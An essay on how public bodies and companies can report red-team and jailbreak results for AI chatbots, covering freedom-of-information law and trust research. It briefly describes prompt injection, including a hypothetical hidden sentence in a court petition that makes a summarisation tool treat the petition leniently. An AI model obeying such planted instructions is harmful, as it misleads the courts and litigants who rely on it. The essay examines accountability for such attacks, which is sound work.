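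If GDS refused, the requester could ask it to reconsider, complain to the information regulator and then appeal to a tribunal. Asking for each item separately would help, because GDS could probably justify withholding the wording of AISI's attacks but would struggle to explain how releasing the number of attempts and successes would help anyone jailbreak the chatbot.

Evidence from some testers is much harder to obtain. The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the Act exempts information supplied by GCHQ whether or not disclosure would serve the public interest. A department that had the NCSC test its system could therefore get a more expert assessment and a stronger legal right to keep the details secret.

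In the United States, someone who is refused government documents can sue, and the judge can read the documents in private. In *Milner v Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy had refused to release maps showing how far an explosion at one of its weapons stores could reach, citing an exemption for internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court ruled that this exemption covers only personnel matters, so the Navy needed a different exemption that covered its security concerns. Swire had warned a decade earlier that if all information on computer security were exempt, the public could not easily find out that the government was protecting its systems badly.

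Brazil's 2011 access to information law lets public bodies classify information whose release would endanger the security of society or the state, for up to five, 15 or 25 years depending on its sensitivity. Even five years is far longer than most prompts and filters stay in use. Courts must inform the CNJ when they reject an appeal for information of public interest, so the CNJ could notice if courts routinely cited security to avoid questions about their AI tools.

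These laws mostly cover public bodies. A customer who doubts a bank's claims about its chatbot generally has no right to see the red-team report, and has to hope a regulator asks for it.

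## Does the evidence change what the public believes?

A customer who did obtain a bank's red-team report would probably struggle to interpret it. Most people judge an AI system from much less information, such as a seal, a news story or their own experience of it. In experiments, such cues sometimes raised trust in systems that nobody had tested, while a mathematical proof of reliability made no difference to trust.

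### Labels and proofs

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to let an adviser invest. Some had a human adviser. The rest had an AI adviser with no assurance of quality, with a certificate from a reliable agency, or with a mathematical proof that it took the investor's preferences into account.

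Average trust in the AI adviser was 3.16 out of 5 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The proof didn't raise trust even though it was by far the strongest evidence, covering everything an investor might enter. The type of assurance explained about 0.3% of the variation in trust, which could easily be due to chance. People who heard about the proof felt they understood the adviser better, although few could have checked the proof.

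The researchers then told half the participants that the investment had succeeded and half that it had failed. Trust differed between these groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect, even though one result is weak evidence about an adviser and the participants had read that the market also played a part. Since the money was imaginary, they may have paid less attention to the proof than real investors would.

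In other experiments, labels did raise trust. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants, that tested a "trustworthy AI" label on fictional systems, including one that screens job applications. In the largest, whose participants were broadly representative of the British population, the label raised trust in a system's competence by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, a longer label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI raised that trust by 0.55 points more than a short one, though the list contained no test results. People also trusted an unlabelled system less if they had seen a labelled one, so a public body might lose trust just because it could not afford a certificate.

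The two groups of researchers treated the absence of a label differently. In their largest experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told people that the unlabelled systems had "not received a certification label", which may have sounded as if the systems had failed a test. In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, but raised it among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals for mathematical verification, although they understood these least.

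People can respond to an AI product's trustworthiness grade without seeing the evidence behind it. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German speakers imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with red, yellow or green labels. Participants trusted products with better grades more and would pay more for them. Pfeuffer deliberately did not explain what a product had to do to earn each colour.

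Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as ones with a yellow label. If labels are voluntary, a deployer with a weak system should therefore prefer no label to a red one.

Certifying a system may also make its later failures more disappointing. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, which summarizes an experiment with 644 people, reports that certification raised initial trust from 3.19 to 3.53. Once people had used the system, its reliability mattered most, and an unreliable system disappointed them more if it was certified.

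### What does admitting a failure cost?

No experiment seems to have tested how people react when a public body admits that someone manipulated its AI. The nearest evidence comes from studies of robots, company crises and other failures of government AI.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's average trust in a robot helping them with construction tasks fell from 76.5 to 57.0 when it failed to deliver materials. After it apologised and displayed a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. Explanations can also help. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust recovered to an average of 7.89 among people whose robot explained itself, compared with 6.21 among people whose robot did not.

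These gains may not last. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate. Accepting fault worked better than denying it, and denial was sometimes worse than not attempting repair at all. Trust fell especially sharply when a robot broke a promise. A deployer that responds to its first prompt injection by promising it will never happen again is therefore taking a considerable risk, because the underlying flaw is so hard to remove.

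The robots' users saw the failures themselves, whereas the public may never hear of an injection unless the deployer discloses it. A deployer that stays silent risks having somebody else reveal the attack. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people considered a company more credible when it disclosed a crisis itself than when another party did so first. That favours early disclosure of attacks that are likely to come out, such as one that produces an offensive reply a user can post online. It is a weaker argument for disclosing an altered court summary that nobody outside the court has noticed. The stronger reason to disclose that is that the litigant may need to challenge the decision.

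One deployer's failure can also damage trust in other deployers. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies in which 3,724 participants read about errors in areas such as benefits and fraud detection. Participants were more likely to generalize from one algorithm's error to other algorithms than from one official's error to other officials. They also saw AI systems as much more alike than people are. A scandal over a court's AI tool could therefore reduce trust in an unrelated tax chatbot.

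The type of failure also affects what people believe. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people infer too much from an AI system's mistakes on tasks that humans find easy. Most legal trainees would know to ignore a hidden sentence telling them to treat a petition leniently, so a tool that obeyed one would look incompetent, even though it might still summarise ordinary petitions well. A deployer that discloses such an attack should explain which of the tool's other work it affects, because people may otherwise assume it affects everything the tool does.

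### Whom do people believe?

Many people are sceptical before they hear any claim about attacks. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of whether people were confident of six good outcomes from government use of AI. On average across member countries, 35% were not confident of any. About 43% expected services better suited to their needs, but only 32% expected governments to protect personal information. People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its AI. A Thai study cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) likewise found that trust in government AI depended largely on trust in government.

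In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest ran two survey experiments on whether a government can convince citizens that a particular AI project is trustworthy. Information about the project's safeguards had little or no effect, and people's existing attitudes mattered more, which limits what an agency can achieve by describing its own safeguards.

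Relying on a company's reputation may not help either. *Building trust through messaging and new e government services in Kenya* (Chen et al., 2026) studied an online government service that did not use AI. Trust in a company did not transfer to the government, but information about the service generally raised trust in government. By analogy, telling people that a chatbot uses Claude might reassure them less than telling them what it does with their questions.

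People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) wanted AI labels to come from a central, independent body. The reasons they gave most often for trust were responsible authorities and personal experience. Personal experience is a poor guide to security, because a system can give a user a hundred good answers and still be easy to manipulate.

No study seems to have compared how much people believe the same claim about a government AI system when it comes from an agency, a regulator, an academic, a journalist or another user. Ipsos's *Veracity Index*, an annual British survey, offers a rough guide. It regularly finds that people trust professors and scientists to tell the truth much more than they trust journalists or government ministers, with civil servants in between. The survey covers honesty in general, so it does not show whether people would believe a professor about prompt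 injection.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that buyers cannot tell trustworthy systems from those whose makers only make a show of responsibility, and proposes independent certification based on outcomes. Such certificates could be good evidence, but the experiments suggest that people would respond mainly to the issuer's reputation, and that an issuer with lax standards might persuade them just as well.

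### Trust in what deserves it

All these studies measured how much people trusted a system. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) argues in *How to trust intelligently* that this is the wrong target, because sensible people want to trust those who are reliable, competent and honest, and to mistrust those who are not. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," and gives the victims of the fraudster Bernard Madoff as an example of people who trusted too much.

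By this standard, a label succeeds if it widens the gap between people's trust in strong systems and their trust in weak ones. A label that raises trust in both equally does nothing useful and harms users of the weak system. The same applies to audits. Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that audit should be linked to trust only because a good audit can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness.

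Publishing more information does not guarantee that the public's beliefs will change. O'Neill's BBC essay *A Point of View* points out that many people will not find the information, will find it hard to understand, or will be unable to tell whether to believe it. She thinks conduct is often better evidence, and gives the example of a shop that takes back unwanted goods with no questions asked. The offer costs little for a shop with good products and a lot for one with bad products, so it passes Spence's test. A department could similarly promise that nobody would pay a penalty for following wrong advice from its chatbot. People could understand that promise without knowing what a jailbreak is.

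Most people will have to rely on someone who has examined the evidence, so the deployer should publish it in a form that critics can use. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which tested GOV.UK Chat's answers in the summer, is a good example. It knows the subject, and taxpayers' advisers read its work. To assess a claim about manipulation, it or a technical partner would need the counts behind each percentage, the rules for judging success, permission to attack a test copy, and an official to answer questions.

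A favourable verdict from such a group would also be stronger evidence than one from a supporter. Randall Calvert showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that advice can be especially informative when it goes against the adviser's known leaning. A group that often criticises a department would probably have published any serious weakness it found.

### Alarm and invitation

Deployers may worry that publicising failed attacks will frighten people who had never thought about them, and there is some evidence for this. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) asked 1,198 people about AI in taxation, welfare and bail decisions. When the descriptions of these uses drew attention to risks, such as the government becoming dependent on AI or citizens being unable to challenge its decisions, people's trust in government and sense of control fell sharply.

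Those descriptions mentioned risks without giving evidence that the government had controlled them, so a report of failed attacks might alarm people less. If the system is weak, some alarm is justified, and O'Neill's argument would count against a deployer that kept people calm by not telling them about the weakness.

The other worry is that publicity attracts attackers. HackMyClaw drew thousands of attempts, but its organiser had asked for them and offered a prize. Boasting about security may also attract attackers. In late 2001 the software company Oracle began to advertise its products as "unbreakable", and within months the researcher David Litchfield published a series of flaws in them. The slogan probably made the products a more attractive target, though Litchfield might have found the flaws anyway.

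No study seems to have measured whether a plain report of failed attacks leads to more attempts. GDS could check this with little effort using its own records. If 1.9% of questions are jailbreak attempts, as in the pilots, 5,000 questions asked before an announcement should contain about 95. If the first 5,000 asked afterward contained 150, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance. GDS would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new trick circulating online.

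### Two ways to state one result

GDS told the public that its guardrails had prevented all 508 jailbreak attempts. It could have described the same result like this:

> During two pilots we detected 508 attempts to trick the chatbot, and we found none that worked. We may have missed some. Even if we missed none, as many as 1 in 170 similar attempts could succeed. These figures do not cover the version in use today.

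No experiment has compared absolute and qualified reassurances about AI security. The closest research, on vaccines, suggests that absolute reassurance can backfire. According to Scientific American, researchers told some people that there was "no evidence" that repeated vaccinations overwhelm the immune system, and others that there was "only sporadic evidence". The first group was more worried and less willing to vaccinate a child. The effect was stronger when the statement came from a source people distrusted, such as a drug company.

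The researchers, Cornelia Betsch and Katharina Sachse, suggested two explanations (BPS Research Digest, 2012). An absolute denial may draw attention to the risk, or it may prompt people who disagree to think of stronger counter-arguments. Betsch and Sachse recommended moderate wording, especially for organisations that don't know how much the public trusts them. Many government deployers are in that position.

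Moderate wording has to be accurate, though. In a separate study by the University of Erfurt, people who read a statement that exaggerated scientific uncertainty thought side effects were more likely and were less willing to vaccinate. Betsch advised describing uncertainty in a way that matches the evidence. A deployer should give a figure when it can, rather than a vague warning that "no system is perfect."

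In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, using statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Adding a numerical range lowered trust in the number and its source only slightly, while saying in words that the number was uncertain lowered it more. Saying that "as many as 1 in 170" attacks may succeed should therefore reduce trust less than saying "we cannot be sure", although an upper limit on successful attacks may frighten people more than a range around an unemployment figure.

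Plain figures can even reassure people. The Communication Initiative's *How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions* describes two trials of short tables that show what happens with and without a vaccine. Information about the benefits could lower people's estimate of the risk of vaccination. A similar table for a chatbot might show how many attempts were made to manipulate it, how many are known to have succeeded, and the worst result of any that did.

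Part of the problem is that confident wording persuades some people. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that people accepted an AI system's advice more often when it expressed high confidence, even if the advice was wrong. A claim such as "All attempts were blocked" may likewise win over people who already trust the deployer, however good or bad its system is, and put off those who don't.

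More detail is not always better. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people chose whether to delegate decisions to AI systems of varying quality. Showing each system's accuracy helped them avoid the bad ones. When most of the systems were bad and people could also see a data quality score, they avoided the bad systems but used the good ones too little, delegating only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. A deployer could put three or four figures in its public statement and the rest in a file for critics.

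A deployer could also test the wording of a public statement before publishing it. One group would read a statement about a system that had withstood a skilled red team, and another would read a statement in the same style about a system that had failed. If both groups were equally willing to rely on the system they read about, the wording would need more work, however reassuring they found it.
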